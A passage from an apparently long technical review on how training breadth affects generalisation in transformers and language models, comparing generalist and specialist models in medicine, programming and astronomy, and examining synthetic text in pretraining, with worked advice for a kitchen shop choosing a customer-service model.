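The best possible method for the training tasks is a Bayesian estimator that assumes no other tasks exist. It averages the coefficients of the M training tasks, weighting each task by exp(−E/2σ²), where E is the task's total squared error on the examples in the prompt and σ² is the noise variance. For new tasks, the best possible method is ridge regression, which allows for any coefficients. It estimates the coefficients w as (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy, where X and y collect the examples in the prompt.

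A version with one coefficient shows the difference. Suppose the training tasks are the prices of two couriers, who charge £1 and £2 per kilogram, and the prompt lists two parcels sent with a third courier, 1 kg for £3 and 2 kg for £6. The correct price for a 3 kg parcel is then £9. With σ² = 0.25, as in the experiments, the Bayesian estimator puts almost all its probability on £2, the closer of the two known prices, and predicts £6. Ridge regression estimates 15/(5 + 0.25), or £2.86 per kilogram, and predicts £8.57.

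With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformer's error matched that of the Bayesian estimator, so it did very well on the training tasks and badly on new ones. With more tasks, its predictions moved towards those of ridge regression. Raventós and colleagues also added training sequences without adding tasks, and found a threshold between 2¹⁴ and 2¹⁵ tasks (16,384 and 32,768). Above this threshold, the extra sequences moved the transformer closer to ridge regression. Below it, they made the transformer worse at new tasks by moving it closer to the Bayesian estimator.

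Above the threshold, the transformer did slightly worse on its training tasks than the Bayesian estimator. It could solve new tasks because it had not fitted the training distribution as closely as possible. Raventós and colleagues also gave the Bayesian estimator whatever amount of blur most improved its results on new tasks, and the transformer still beat it. This suggests that the transformer had not simply stored a blurred version of the training tasks.

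The threshold was lower for a smaller transformer, between 2¹¹ and 2¹² tasks. It rose with the number of coefficients, from roughly 2¹⁴ tasks for 8 coefficients to 2¹⁶ for 32. This growth is slow compared with the number of tasks needed to fill the space, which rises exponentially.

### How long the general solution lasts

Training the smaller transformer for four times as long did not move its threshold, which suggests that the general solution is stable. *In-Context Learning Before Specialisation* (Cagnetta and Christensen, 2026) gives a reason to doubt this. In its setting, each document is a string of tokens drawn at random from one of D topics, and each topic assigns probabilities to K possible tokens. A specialised model stores the topics and infers which one a document comes from. A general model counts how often each token has appeared in the document so far and gives it a probability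 of (its count + 1)/(t + K) of coming next, where t is the number of tokens so far.

With a vocabulary of K tokens and D topics, the general rule needs about K² parameters, however many topics there are, while storing the topics takes about DK. For 32 tokens and 512 topics, that is 1,024 against 16,384. Cagnetta and Christensen's theory predicts that a model learns the general rule first and switches to stored topics once the number of training tokens exceeds DK, or about 128 documents of 128 tokens in this example. In one-layer transformers, loss on unseen topics fell and then rose, as predicted. Cagnetta and Christensen conclude that the general solution is bound to be temporary as data grows, unless the model is constrained, for example by a limit on its size or training time.

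The regression results don't fit this explanation neatly. At the threshold, 2¹⁵ tasks with eight coefficients each amount to 262,144 numbers, yet the transformer trained on about two billion example pairs without returning to the specialised solution. The count may not carry over from topics to regression. If it does, the network's size or training must have kept it at the general solution. Either way, developers should track performance on tasks excluded from training, because held-out examples of the training tasks would not reveal a switch back to the specialised solution.

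### Covering the space of tasks

Raventós and colleagues drew their new tasks from the same distribution as the training tasks. In *When can in-context learning generalize out of task distribution?*, Goddard, Smith and colleagues (2025) tested transformers on tasks from outside the training region. Each task is a vector of ten coefficients with unit length, so it is a point on a sphere in ten dimensions. The training tasks came from a cap around one pole, and the researchers varied the cap's half-angle from 15° to 180°, where the cap covers the whole sphere. Every training prompt used a new task, so only the coverage was limited.

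When trained on caps smaller than about 120°, the transformer did well on tasks inside the cap and worse the further a task lay outside it. From about 120° upwards, it did well on all tasks, even those near the opposite pole. Noise in the examples raised this threshold to about 135°. A Bayesian estimator whose prior covers only the cap would never choose a task outside it, so here too the transformer generalised by departing from the best solution for its training distribution.

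A 120° cap contains about 94% of all tasks in ten dimensions, because most of the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near the equator. In three dimensions, where the change also came near 120°, it contains 75%. The experiments therefore show that a transformer trained on most of the task space can generalise to the rest, which is a much weaker result than generalising from a small part of it.

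Goddard and colleagues also trained 480 models to see how coverage interacts with the number of tasks. Models trained on few tasks failed even on new tasks inside the cap. Models trained on many tasks from a narrow cap handled new tasks inside it but not outside. Only models trained on many tasks with wide coverage did well everywhere. For the shop, this suggests that training a model on a thousand variations of the refund question would not prepare it for questions about customs.

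The specialised solution can work better when the prompt contains only a few examples. In that setting, models trained on narrow caps beat ordinary least squares, a general method, on tasks inside the cap because they could rule out most answers in advance.

### Breadth in reinforcement learning

For language models, the most direct tests of training breadth vary the number of reinforcement learning (RL) environments. An environment consists of problems to solve or a simulated world to act in, and a program that scores the result.

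In *RLVE*, Zeng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) built 400 environments by hand, including sorting, Sudoku and integration. They trained four models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters on 1, 4, 16 or 256 of them, each set containing the smaller ones, and tested the models on 2,500 problems from 50 other environments. All four models did better when trained on larger sets. A single environment can generate unlimited problems, so the smaller sets weren't short of data. The result fits the regression finding that more examples of a few tasks do not replace more tasks. However, the test environments came from the same suite, so they were probably closer to the training environments than most real tasks are.

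Zeng and colleagues also used outside benchmarks. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model that had stopped improving with training on about 136,000 varied problems. Training it on all 400 environments raised its average score on six tests of maths, coding and logic by 3.37 points in about 1,100 GPU hours, compared with 0.49 points in 3,600 hours from more training on the old problems. The model had not seen the new environments before, and they became harder as it improved, so breadth may explain only part of the difference.

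Two smaller comparisons also suggest that broader training generalises better. In *Forge* (2026), RL on ten types of optimisation problem gave a score of 53.6 on out-of-distribution tests, against 53.0 for three types with 3.3 times as much data on each. That 0.6-point margin is very small, although the paper calls the result striking. In *A Deep Dive into Scaling RL for Code Generation with Synthetic Data* (2026), training on 20,000 synthetic problems from four environments improved Llama 3.1 8B's maths test scores more than training on 25,000 real programming-contest problems did. The two datasets also differ in origin, so the larger gain may not come from breadth alone.

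A model trained in one environment may improve little in others, or get worse, and broader training has to overcome this. Xi, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?*, trained Qwen2.5 models to act in one of five simulated environments and tested them in the other four. The 7-billion-parameter model gained an average of 41 points in the environment it trained on and 3.4 points in the others. Liu, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Paying Less Generalization Tax*, ran a similar experiment with Llama 3.1 8B and found that performance mostly fell in the environments it hadn't trained on. The table gives some of the results for WebShop (online shopping), ALFWorld (household tasks), SearchQA (questions that need a search engine) and BabyAI (moving around a grid).

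| Study | Model | Trained on | Tested on | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | SearchQA | WebShop | 28.6 | 47.1 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | BabyAI | WebShop | 28.6 | 10.3 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 7B | ALFWorld | WebShop | 28.6 | 34.3 |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | ALFWorld | WebShop | 34.4 | 15.2 |
| Xi and colleagues | Qwen2.5 3B | WebShop | ALFWorld | 13.2 | 23.1 |
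| Liu and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | WebShop | ALFWorld | 25.8 | 10.8 |

The same pair of environments helped one model and harmed another, so a developer can't tell from existing results which training will transfer. The studies also differ in scoring and setup, which may explain some of the disagreement.

Xi and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that training on BabyAI did damage because the environment lists the permitted actions at every step and the agent came to depend on the list. Training on another environment as well did not reliably prevent the damage. An agent trained on a crafting game scored 38.3 on WebShop, but only 23.0 after further training on BabyAI. Xi and colleagues also trained one agent on a mixture of all five environments, with good results, but tested it only on those five.

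The choice of environments seems to matter as well as the number. Liu and colleagues found that training on environments with long descriptions and long plans did less damage to other skills. Training on Sokoban, an abstract box-pushing puzzle, did less damage than training on the more realistic ALFWorld. They treat this finding as only indicative because they had just four environments. They then tested part of this finding by adding irrelevant details to the descriptions in about half of the training episodes. After WebShop training, success on ALFWorld was 17.8% with the added details and 10.8% without them, both below the original 25.8%.

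Results for school-like subjects are just as uneven. *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (2025) found that maths, coding and science benefited from RL in other domains, while logic, simulation and table problems mostly needed training data from their own domain. Training on a uniform mixture of all six caused little apparent interference. In *When Domains Interact* (2026), training on logic problems raised logic accuracy to about 97%, while models trained on other domains mostly levelled off near 30%. Models trained on science and then maths scored 12.9 points lower on science than models trained on science alone. *Can One Domain Help Others?* (2025) reported that maths training helped with puzzles but often hurt coding. In *REASONING GYM* (2025), training on games improved algebra by 21.8% even though the model remained poor at the games.

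In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation for both gains and losses. They trained a Qwen model and a Gemma model on the same 48,000 maths problems, and the two models' scores on many other tasks moved in opposite directions. Adding 5,000 coding problems to Qwen's training improved its coding but did not help on every task. After maths training, Qwen's solutions used an average of 2.66 distinct approaches per question, down from 3.24.

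In one mathematical account of reinforcement learning, training makes a model more likely to use approaches that solve the training problems, and this preference spreads to new problems with similar features. Performance on a new task improves if the favoured approaches solve it. If none of them does, the model becomes less likely to use the approaches that would have worked. On this account, training on a broad mixture of problems helps because it favours approaches that work across many of them, but it can still suppress an approach that only a rare task needs.

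### The case for breadth and the case against

The strongest argument for breadth is that tasks share structure. If refund, warranty and trade-in questions all require finding and applying a clause, a model can learn that step once. In the topic model, the general rule stays the same size as tasks multiply while the store of topics grows, so learning the rule becomes more advantageous. But a common rule has to exist, and the logic results suggest that some domains have little in common with the rest.

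Broad training also makes a new request more likely to resemble something the model has seen, which helps even if the model learns no general method. But the number of possible combinations grows too fast for training to cover them all. Defenders of breadth can reply that a model may need far less than full coverage, because the regression threshold grew only in proportion to the number of coefficients.

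A third benefit is that fewer shortcuts work. An agent can't rely on a list of permitted actions if most of its environments don't provide one. Variety helps only if the environments differ in the feature that makes the shortcut possible. If all 256 environments stated the goal in the first line, a model could learn to look for it only there, and adding more environments of the same kind would not correct the habit.

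Limited capacity can favour learning a general rule over storing individual tasks. In the regression experiments, a larger version of the small transformer needed more tasks before it generalised. This partly addresses critics' concern that generalist training makes many tasks share a model's limited capacity, though the concern still applies when the tasks have no rule in common.

Interference is harder to dismiss because it appears throughout the RL results. The best reply is that much of it comes from training on one domain alone or on domains in sequence, and that mixing domains can reduce it. However, a broad mixture can also make the skills it omits more fragile. Liu and colleagues found that skills included in supervised fine-tuning before RL held up better during the later RL, but a skill left out of the fine-tuning data became more fragile.

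A broad set of training environments is also expensive to build. Zeng and colleagues wrote theirs by hand because leading language models could not reliably produce good ones in early trials. But a large narrow dataset can cost more. Zeng and colleagues cite DeepMath-103K, a collection of maths problems, which cost about $138,000 and took about 127,000 GPU hours to build. In a matched comparison, training on their environments gave results about two points better than training on DeepMath-103K.

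A more basic objection is that generality may have no value of its own. People who want a general system usually want it for particular tasks, such as solving maths problems, writing code or adapting to a new job. If a set of narrow models could do all of these, it is unclear what a general one would add. The best reply is that nobody can list every task in advance. In the regression experiments, the Bayesian estimator has a perfect solution for every training task but still fails on a new one. This reply concedes that generality is valuable only for what it makes possible, but that is enough reason for a developer to want it. If the tasks really were few and fixed, the objection would succeed, and a specialised solution would probably work better.

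### From regression to large models

The regression experiments show that a network trained in the ordinary way on a finite set of tasks can learn a method that works beyond them, and that adding tasks can produce such a method when adding examples cannot. Developers can't use these results to determine how many tasks a language model needs, because the regression tasks all obey one simple rule and differ only in their coefficients. Goddard and colleagues found similar changes in classification and in a small nonlinear problem, but they also cite studies in which transformers failed when the inputs themselves shifted or when the test tasks were at right angles to the training tasks.

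Language tasks are also hard to count. Raventós and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how to divide a large body of text into tasks or measure its diversity. For example, refund requests for a kettle and a toaster could count as one task or two.

RL on a language model also differs because pretraining has already given the model many general abilities. Training on 256 environments may mainly teach it to use those abilities more often, without any switch from memorising to using a general method. Cheng and colleagues found that 12.7% of responses after RL used an approach absent from 16 samples of the original model's answers, but the original model may have used some of those approaches too rarely for them to appear in the samples. None of the RL experiments locates a threshold, and Zeng and colleagues tested only four set sizes, too few to distinguish a threshold from steady improvement.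 Their results support the advice to add environments, but not the stronger claim that the model's way of solving problems changes abruptly.

To test the value of breadth on its own emails, the shop could sort them into 60 types of request, set ten types aside, and train separate models on 5, 15 and 50 of the others, using 2,000 emails for each model. It should choose the smaller sets at random and repeat the test with a few different selections, so that one lucky choice of types doesn't decide the result. If scores on the ten unseen types rise with the number of training types, breadth is helping, since every model trains on the same number of emails. If they don't, the shop should collect examples of each important type rather than rely on transfer.

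## Choosing a generalist or a specialist model

If training on many tasks helps a model with new ones, a broadly trained model may be a good choice even for a narrow job. But a smaller model trained for that job may do it better, and usually costs less to run. The kitchen shop has to choose between them before deciding what data to collect. In this section, "out-of-distribution" means far from the specialist's training data, whether or not the text resembles the model's own output.

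### Four options

People use "specialist" to mean several things. The shop could train a model from scratch on customer emails alone. It could train a generalist further on those emails, either by fine-tuning or by continued pretraining, which means more next-token prediction on a large body of domain text. It could give a generalist a good prompt without training it further. Or it could buy a customer-service product that combines a model (often a generalist) with a search engine, other tools and an interface designed for the job.

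Evidence about one of these options doesn't settle the question for another. If a general-purpose chatbot beats a specialist product, the cause may be the product's search engine, in which case the result doesn't show whether training on domain text helps. If a small fine-tuned model beats a large one that hasn't been fine-tuned, fine-tuning the large one might have worked better still.

Many researchers used to expect models trained on a specific domain to always beat general ones. *Generalist large language models in a specialized world* (2026) traces this belief through medical models such as BioBERT, BioGPT and Meditron, and Bloomberg acted on it in finance by building BloombergGPT in 2023. *Toward trustworthy diagnostic AI* (2026) reports that a general model later matched or beat medically fine-tuned models on standard tests by using a prompting method called Medprompt. Medprompt selects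 similar worked examples, has the model write out its reasoning, and combines its answers over shuffled answer options. *OpenMedLM* (2024) reports a similar result for open models. All of these models are now too old to guide a choice between a generalist and a specialist.

### Competitive programming

The International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI) is an annual programming contest whose problems are divided into subtasks. OpenAI entered the 2024 contest with o1-ioi, a system prepared for the event. It wrote 10,000 candidate programs for each subtask, and a complex hand-designed procedure chose which to submit. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes how OpenAI later gave the same six problems to a version of o3, its next general reasoning model. With only 1,000 programs per problem and a much simpler selection method, o3 scored higher than o1-ioi and passed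 the gold-medal threshold with 50 submissions. In its reasoning, o3 reproduced part of the hand-designed strategy.

But o3 was also a newer model, and OpenAI credits large-scale reinforcement learning for o3's result. The comparison therefore shows that a later generalist can outperform a system built for one contest, but not what the same engineering would have added to o3.

Engineering of this kind can still help a general model. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (Samadi, Ficek et al., 2025) reports a gold-medal-level result on the 2025 contest with gpt-oss-120b, a general model that anyone can download. The system generates many programs, groups those that behave alike, ranks the groups and submits programs from them in turn. Any such system the shop builds will probably lose value as general models improve.

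### Medical images

Zhong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Can Generalist Vision Language Models (VLMs) Rival Specialist Medical VLMs?*, paired general models that handle images and text with medical counterparts, such as LLaVA with LLaVA-Med. They tested the models both as released and after light fine-tuning. On chest X-rays, a specialist called MedCLIP scored 90.6% as released, while BLIP2, a generalist, did little better than guessing. After fine-tuning, BLIP2 scored over 98%. (The measure is AUROC, the chance that a model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one, so guessing gives 50%.)

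That comparison is between a tuned model and an untuned one, so it mainly shows that light fine-tuning can make up for a lack of medical pretraining. Photographs of skin lesions are a better test of breadth because they differ greatly from the specialists' usual images. Fine-tuned generalists scored over 87% on them, while MedCLIP stayed below 80%. But the generalists had already trained on skin images, so the result is good evidence that they can learn a new type of image, but not that they can handle one without training on it.

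Zhang, Chen and Zhou (2025), in *Can General-Purpose Omnimodels Compete with Specialists?*, tested a generalist with no such preparation. They asked Gemini 2.5 Pro to outline polyps, breast tumours or retinal blood vessels using its image-generation tool. For each task, they compared it with a specialist network on the 5% of images where the specialist did best and the 5% where it did worst. They scored both models by Dice coefficient, which is twice the area shared by the predicted and true regions, divided by the sum of the two regions' areas.

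| Task | Images | Specialist | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polyps | Easiest 5% | 97.4% | 87.7% |
| Polyps | Hardest 5% | 4.3% | 23.6% |
| Breast tumours | Easiest 5% | 95.2% | 70.5% |
| Breast tumours | Hardest 5% | 3.1% | 21.1% |
| Retinal vessels | Easiest 5% | 91.5% | 62.4% |
| Retinal vessels | Hardest 5% | 58.7% | 28.3% |

Zhang and colleagues conclude that the generalist is more robust on hard polyp and tumour images. This conclusion is doubtful because they defined "hard" images as those the specialist failed on. Almost any other model would look better than the specialist on those images, perhaps even a second copy of it trained from a different random seed. A fairer test would choose hard images without reference to either model, for instance by how much doctors disagree about them. The retinal result is more convincing because the specialist scored twice as high as Gemini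 even on the images where the specialist did worst.

Scores of 21% to 24% are also too low for clinical use. Zhang and colleagues suggest using the generalist as a second opinion, which is reasonable if a doctor reviews any image where the two outlines differ greatly.

### Fine-tuning a small model for a domain

In *Small LLMs for Medical NLP*, Ferrazzi, Franzin and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned six models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on Italian medical tasks, such as finding drug names in clinical text, filling in case report forms and answering exam questions. The training set had about 5,500 examples, and training each model took about two hours on one GPU. The best, Qwen3-1.7B, averaged 63.9, against 54.7 for Qwen3-32B, a much larger generalist that was given only four examples in its prompt. On six datasets left out of training, the larger model did better, scoring 61.7 against 39.3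 for the small one.

Part of the reversal comes from a change in the mix of tasks. The six unfamiliar datasets contain only exam questions and entity recognition (finding terms such as diseases in a text), and the large model was already better at exam questions. On the familiar data, the small model averages 63.3 on these two tasks and the large one 66.3. The small model's deficit on them still grew from 3 points on the familiar datasets to 22 on the unfamiliar ones.

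The small model scored 6.1 points higher on unfamiliar data after fine-tuning than before, even though the untuned version was given four examples and a forced output format. The larger model still generalised better. Ferrazzi and colleagues did not fine-tune Qwen3-32B, so their results don't show whether a hospital with enough computing power should do so.

### When the generalist is a newer model

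In *Rethinking Domain Specialization for Open-Ended Scientific Reasoning in Astronomy Language Models* (Lama, Das and colleagues, 2026), general and astronomy models answered 204 written questions from the USA Astronomy and Astrophysics Olympiad. GPT-5 graded the answers, with half marks for partly correct ones. These are some of the scores:

| Model | Type | Score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | General | 70.8% |
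| GPT-OSS 120B | General | 65.4% |
| AstroSage 70B | Astronomy | 33.3% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | General | 32.8% |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | General | 26.0% |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | General | 12.0% |
| AstroSage 8B | Astronomy | 10.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | General | 1.7% |

AstroSage 70B scored seven points higher than the general Llama of the same size, so astronomy training may have helped. AstroSage 8B's eight-point gain is less convincing because its baseline, Llama 3.1 8B, seems to be a version that wasn't trained to follow instructions, and an older Llama of the same size that had this training beat AstroSage 8B.

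Either gain is small compared with the 37-point gap between AstroSage 70B and GPT-5.5. The scores also depend on the grader. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded the same answers, GPT-OSS 20B rose to 48.8% and AstroSage 70B only to 36.3%, so a general model less than a third of the specialist's size was clearly ahead.

Lama and colleagues warn that this is not a definitive test of domain training, because nobody had adapted the strongest current generalists to astronomy. The questions were also public, so some models may have seen them in training. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* (2026) gives a similar warning. Most of the medical models it tested did no better than several generalists, but the models also differed in age, size and overall ability.

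MedGemma-27B was the exception in the HIV tests, where it often ranked second. MedGemma is a family of models that Google made by training its general Gemma 3 models further on medical data. According to *An open vision-language model for diverse medical applications* (2026), MedGemma scored only slightly lower on general tests than Gemma 3 models of the same size, and it beat much larger generalists on medical images. The computing cost of the 4-billion-parameter version was one five-hundredth that of the most expensive model in the comparison. The best argument for adapting a generalist may therefore be that a small adapted model is good enough and far cheaper, even where a larger one is more accurate.

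### Continued pretraining

Continued pretraining needs much more text than fine-tuning, and its benefits are less certain. Ferrazzi and colleagues continued pretraining six models on about 406 million words of Italian medical text before fine-tuning them. This raised one model's score from 56.8 to 59.4 and lowered the other five models' scores by 5 to 21 points.

In *Specializing Without Forgetting*, Ahuja and Blevins (2026) trained one version of Gemma 3 4B on 32 languages from five families, and a separate specialist version for each family. The table gives averages for the training languages. ChrF measures how closely a translation matches a reference translation at the character level, from 0 to 100.

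| Measure | Original model | All languages together | Family specialists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | 10.19 | 7.20 | 7.30 |
| Reading comprehension | 69.9% | 60.2% | 69.6% |
| Translation (ChrF) | 33.3 | 53.7 | 44.1 |

The joint model became much better at predicting text and translating, but its reading comprehension score fell by almost 10 points. A developer who tracked only perplexity would have missed this drop. The family specialists maintained their reading comprehension but improved less in translation.

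The translation scores are weaker evidence for joint training than they look. The joint model was trained on 25 billion tokens and each specialist on 5 billion, so the joint model's training text was more varied, but there was also more of it. The specialist for Austronesian languages, which include Malay and Samoan, also returned an empty answer more than half the time. Without that family, the joint model's advantage falls from 9.6 points to 4.4.

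Ahuja and Blevins also tested 22 related languages left out of the new training. The joint model's perplexity on these languages was worse than the original model's in every family. Translation into English improved from 31.8 to 51.3, but translation from English barely changed. No version beat the original model on comprehension in these languages. Training on related languages was therefore a poor substitute for training on the language itself, except for translation into English.

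Developers can partly control how far a model specialises. *Training Specialist Models without Reasoning Trajectories for Domain Expert Distillation* (Tu, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained specialists from Qwen3-8B in subjects such as chemistry and physics, using a penalty on KL divergence from the original model to limit how far each could drift. Changing the penalty's strength traded accuracy in the subject against general ability. Students trained on a specialist's answers had a similar balance between the two, with a rank correlation of 0.96 over 27 comparisons. Some developers use this transfer to combine specialist and generalist training. DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was made by training several specialists and distilling their abilities into one generalist.

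### Models trained only on the task

Training on a single narrow task can also work very well, particularly for data other than ordinary text and everyday photographs. Xu, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, examined genomics, satellite imaging and time series. In each field, they compared foundation models, which are pretrained on a large amount of the field's data and then fine-tuned for particular tasks, with simple networks trained only on data from the target task. The simple networks were no more complicated than a slightly modified standard image architecture, but with careful tuning they matched or beat the foundation models in all three fields.

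This counts against the idea that more and broader data always produces a better model. It is also a reason to avoid weak baselines, since a new foundation model can look impressive beside a poorly tuned simple network. But Xu and colleagues did not test general-purpose language models, and they studied tasks that had their own training data. Their results don't show which kind of model would perform better when that data is scarce or conditions change.

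The shop's closest equivalent is a filter that sorts emails by topic. The shop should train a small classifier on its own labelled emails before paying for anything larger, because a small one is cheap and may be enough.

### The dispute over clinical tools

In 2026, two studies reached opposite conclusions about whether doctors get better answers from general chatbots or from products built for medicine. Both tested OpenEvidence, which answers clinical questions and cites the medical literature.

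Vishwanath, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) argued for generalist models in a preprint, *Generalist Large Language Models Outperform Clinical Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. One peer reviewer wrote that this version had "fundamental flaws" but that its main observation might be right. The team then added real clinical questions and newer models, and *Nature Medicine* published the revised paper in June 2026 as *General-Purpose Large Language Models Outperform Specialized Clinical AI Tools on Medical Benchmarks*. The generalists beat two clinical tools, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI. Later that month, Feng, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries*, surveyed physicians, who put OpenEvidence ahead.

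The comparison below draws on Feng and colleagues' paper and on a news report by Spichak (2026), in *Generalist Versus Specialist*.

| | Vishwanath and colleagues | Feng and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| General models | GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.8 |
| Real questions | 100, from an organisation's ChatGPT system | 620, from OpenEvidence users |
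| Physicians | 12, from one institution | 149, from 36 states, matched to questions by specialty |
| Rating method | A score for each answer alone | A choice between two answers |
| Benchmark questions | 500, with three AI models as judges | 187, with physicians as judges |
| Data released | Rating guide and sample questions | Questions, answers and ratings |

Feng and colleagues scored each system by the percentage of comparisons it won minus the percentage it lost. For accuracy, OpenEvidence scored +24.7 points, Claude and Gemini were both close to zero, and GPT-5.5 scored −21.1. Many comparisons were ties. Against GPT-5.5, for example, OpenEvidence won 45%, lost about 15%, and tied the rest.

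Newer models can't fully explain the disagreement, because Gemini 3.1 Pro appears in both studies. The source of the questions may matter more. In each study, the questions favoured the winning side because they came from its own kind of user. Doctors may well send a tool the questions it handles best, a possibility Feng and colleagues acknowledge. On questions from HealthBench, a separate benchmark, OpenEvidence's lead in accuracy fell to 14.1 points.

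The grading also differed. Marzyeh Ghassemi, an MIT researcher who wasn't involved in either study, told Spichak that Vishwanath and colleagues' broad rating scale would favour general models because they write more fluently. In Feng and colleagues' study, GPT-5.5 gave the shorter answer in 83% of its comparisons, and every system did better on accuracy when its answer was longer. Answer length may have hurt GPT-5.5, but it can't explain OpenEvidence's lead over Claude and Gemini, whose answers were about as long.

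Vishwanath and colleagues used AI judges for the benchmark questions, but this alone is unlikely to explain the opposite results. When Feng and colleagues tried AI judges, the AI rankings generally matched the physicians' on which system was best, although they differed on the others.

Both studies also face questions about conflicts of interest. OpenEvidence called for the *Nature Medicine* paper to be retracted, alleging that the researchers had an undisclosed conflict of interest because they had asked for access to OpenEvidence's system to build a competing product. Eric Oermann, one of the researchers, replied that they stand by the results and disclosed relevant interests as the rules require. Feng and colleagues have no affiliation with OpenEvidence, but the company ran their survey and paid the physicians. It emailed 12,000 physicians, of whom only 1.2% completed the evaluation. Physicians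 without an OpenEvidence account also preferred its answers, though by a smaller margin.

These interests don't show that either result is wrong. Feng and colleagues' study is larger and easier to check. It gives fairly good evidence that physicians prefer OpenEvidence's answers on the kinds of question its users ask, but it doesn't show that the product is better for every clinical question.

Neither study shows whether medical training helps, because the products they test differ in more than training. OpenEvidence combines a model with medical sources and a style of answer designed for doctors, while the general models in Feng and colleagues' study could search the web. To isolate the effect of training, researchers would have to give a general model and a medical model the same sources and instructions. The products also keep changing. According to Bruce (2026), in *OpenEvidence’s new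 model achieves 1st perfect score on medical AI benchmark*, OpenEvidence released three new models in September, and another of its models scored 100% on MedQA, one of the benchmarks Vishwanath and colleagues had used. There is still little evidence on whether any of these tools improves patients' health.

### A procedure for choosing

The shop should start with the best current generalist it can afford, give it a careful prompt and the relevant policy documents, and test it on the held-out customer emails. Facts that change, such as the returns period, belong in those documents, where the shop can update them in a minute instead of retraining a model. If the replies are good enough at an acceptable price, the shop does not need a specialist.

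A test of a specialist model against a generalist has to use a current generalist. In *GastroGPT* (2025), experts gave a model customised for gastroenterology 8.1 out of 10, against 5.2 for GPT-4 and 7.0 for Claude. The study used only ten simulated cases, and developers have long since replaced the generalists it tested, so the result is almost no evidence about which kind of model to choose today.

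If the generalist falls short or costs too much, the shop can fine-tune a small model and test both on familiar and unfamiliar emails. Suppose the small model answers 92% of familiar emails correctly but only 74% of unfamiliar ones, while the generalist manages 88% and 86%. The small model is 4 points better on familiar emails and 12 points worse on unfamiliar ones, so it is more accurate overall as long as fewer than a quarter of emails are unfamiliar. A shop about to open in a new country may soon exceed that share. This calculation counts all mistakes equally, so the shop should give more weight to expensive ones, such as promising a refund it doesn't owe.

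The amount of domain data limits the choice of training method. The Italian results suggest that a few thousand good examples can be enough for fine-tuning. Continued pretraining needs far more. At 200 words each, the shop's 20,000 emails come to 4 million words. That is about a hundredth of the Italian medical collection, and training on that collection did more harm than good. Training from scratch makes sense mainly for a narrow task with plenty of labelled data, or for a type of data that general models handle badly.

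Whether the small model saves money depends on the number of emails. Suppose the large model costs 2p per email, the small one costs 0.1p, and preparing, training and testing the small one costs £3,000. The shop then needs about 158,000 emails to recover its money, which would take nearly eight years at 20,000 a year. A retailer with a million emails a year would recover it in about two months. An organisation that can't send its data to an outside company may need a model it can run itself, even if that costs more, but that model can still be a generalist.

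The shop can also use both, sending routine refund questions to the small model and everything else to the generalist. This works only if the shop can reliably recognise unfamiliar emails, so it should test the sorting step as carefully as the replies. It should repeat the comparison whenever a much better or cheaper generalist appears. The test emails and cleaned training examples will still be useful then, even if the small model is not.

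## Mixing generated text into pretraining, once and over generations

Continued pretraining takes far more text than a single business can supply, and pretraining from scratch takes much more still. Developers increasingly fill the gap with model-generated text. In this section, "out-of-distribution" means unlikely to appear in human writing. Generated text is typical of the model that produced it but may differ from human writing, and the differences can grow when later models train on it.

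### Rephrased pages and generated textbooks

Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, compared two ways of generating pretraining text. In rephrasing, a model rewrites an existing web page as clear, Wikipedia-style prose or as questions and answers, so the facts come from the page. In textbook-style generation, the model gets only a topic taken from the web and writes chapters about it, often with exercises. These chapters rely on what the model has already learned, including its mistakes.

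Kang and colleagues used Mistral-7B-Instruct, a 7-billion-parameter model, to generate most of the text. They mixed the generated text with pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and trained more than 1,000 models with up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens.

| Generated text | Used alone | Mixed with web pages | Best share found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrased as clear prose | No real gain over web pages | Better than web pages alone | About 30% |
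| Rephrased as questions and answers | No real gain over web pages | Better than web pages alone | About 50% for small runs, 30% for larger ones |
| Textbook-style | Clearly worse than web pages | One-third helped after about 20 billion tokens, two-thirds did harm | Often under 5% for small runs, more for larger ones |

With the larger amounts of training data, models trained on one-third rephrased text and two-thirds web pages reached a given loss 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web pages alone. This speed-up doesn't account for the work of rewriting billions of tokens. The web pages were unfiltered, and rephrasing removes clutter and bad grammar, so part of the gain may come from cleaning. A developer who already filters pages carefully might gain less.

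The best share of 30% is approximate, because the finer search tested 20% and 50% but nothing in between. The main experiments included a one-third share, which performed about as well as two-thirds, and slightly better as models grew.

A larger generator did not always help. Text rephrased by an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was more useful than text from a 3-billion-parameter one, but a 70-billion-parameter model did no better than the 8-billion one, and its clear-prose rewrites were worse. Kang and colleagues also compared word frequencies using KL divergence and found that the original web pages were closest to the test sets, so resemblance to the test sets does not explain why rephrased text helped.

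These results leave most of the question about robustness open. Kang and colleagues measured only loss, averaged over Wikipedia articles and 14 kinds of English text from The Pile. Some of these texts differ considerably from ordinary web pages, so the average includes the effect of mild distribution shifts, but a higher loss on one rare kind of writing could go unnoticed in it. They did not measure accuracy or test the models on reworded questions or against attacks.

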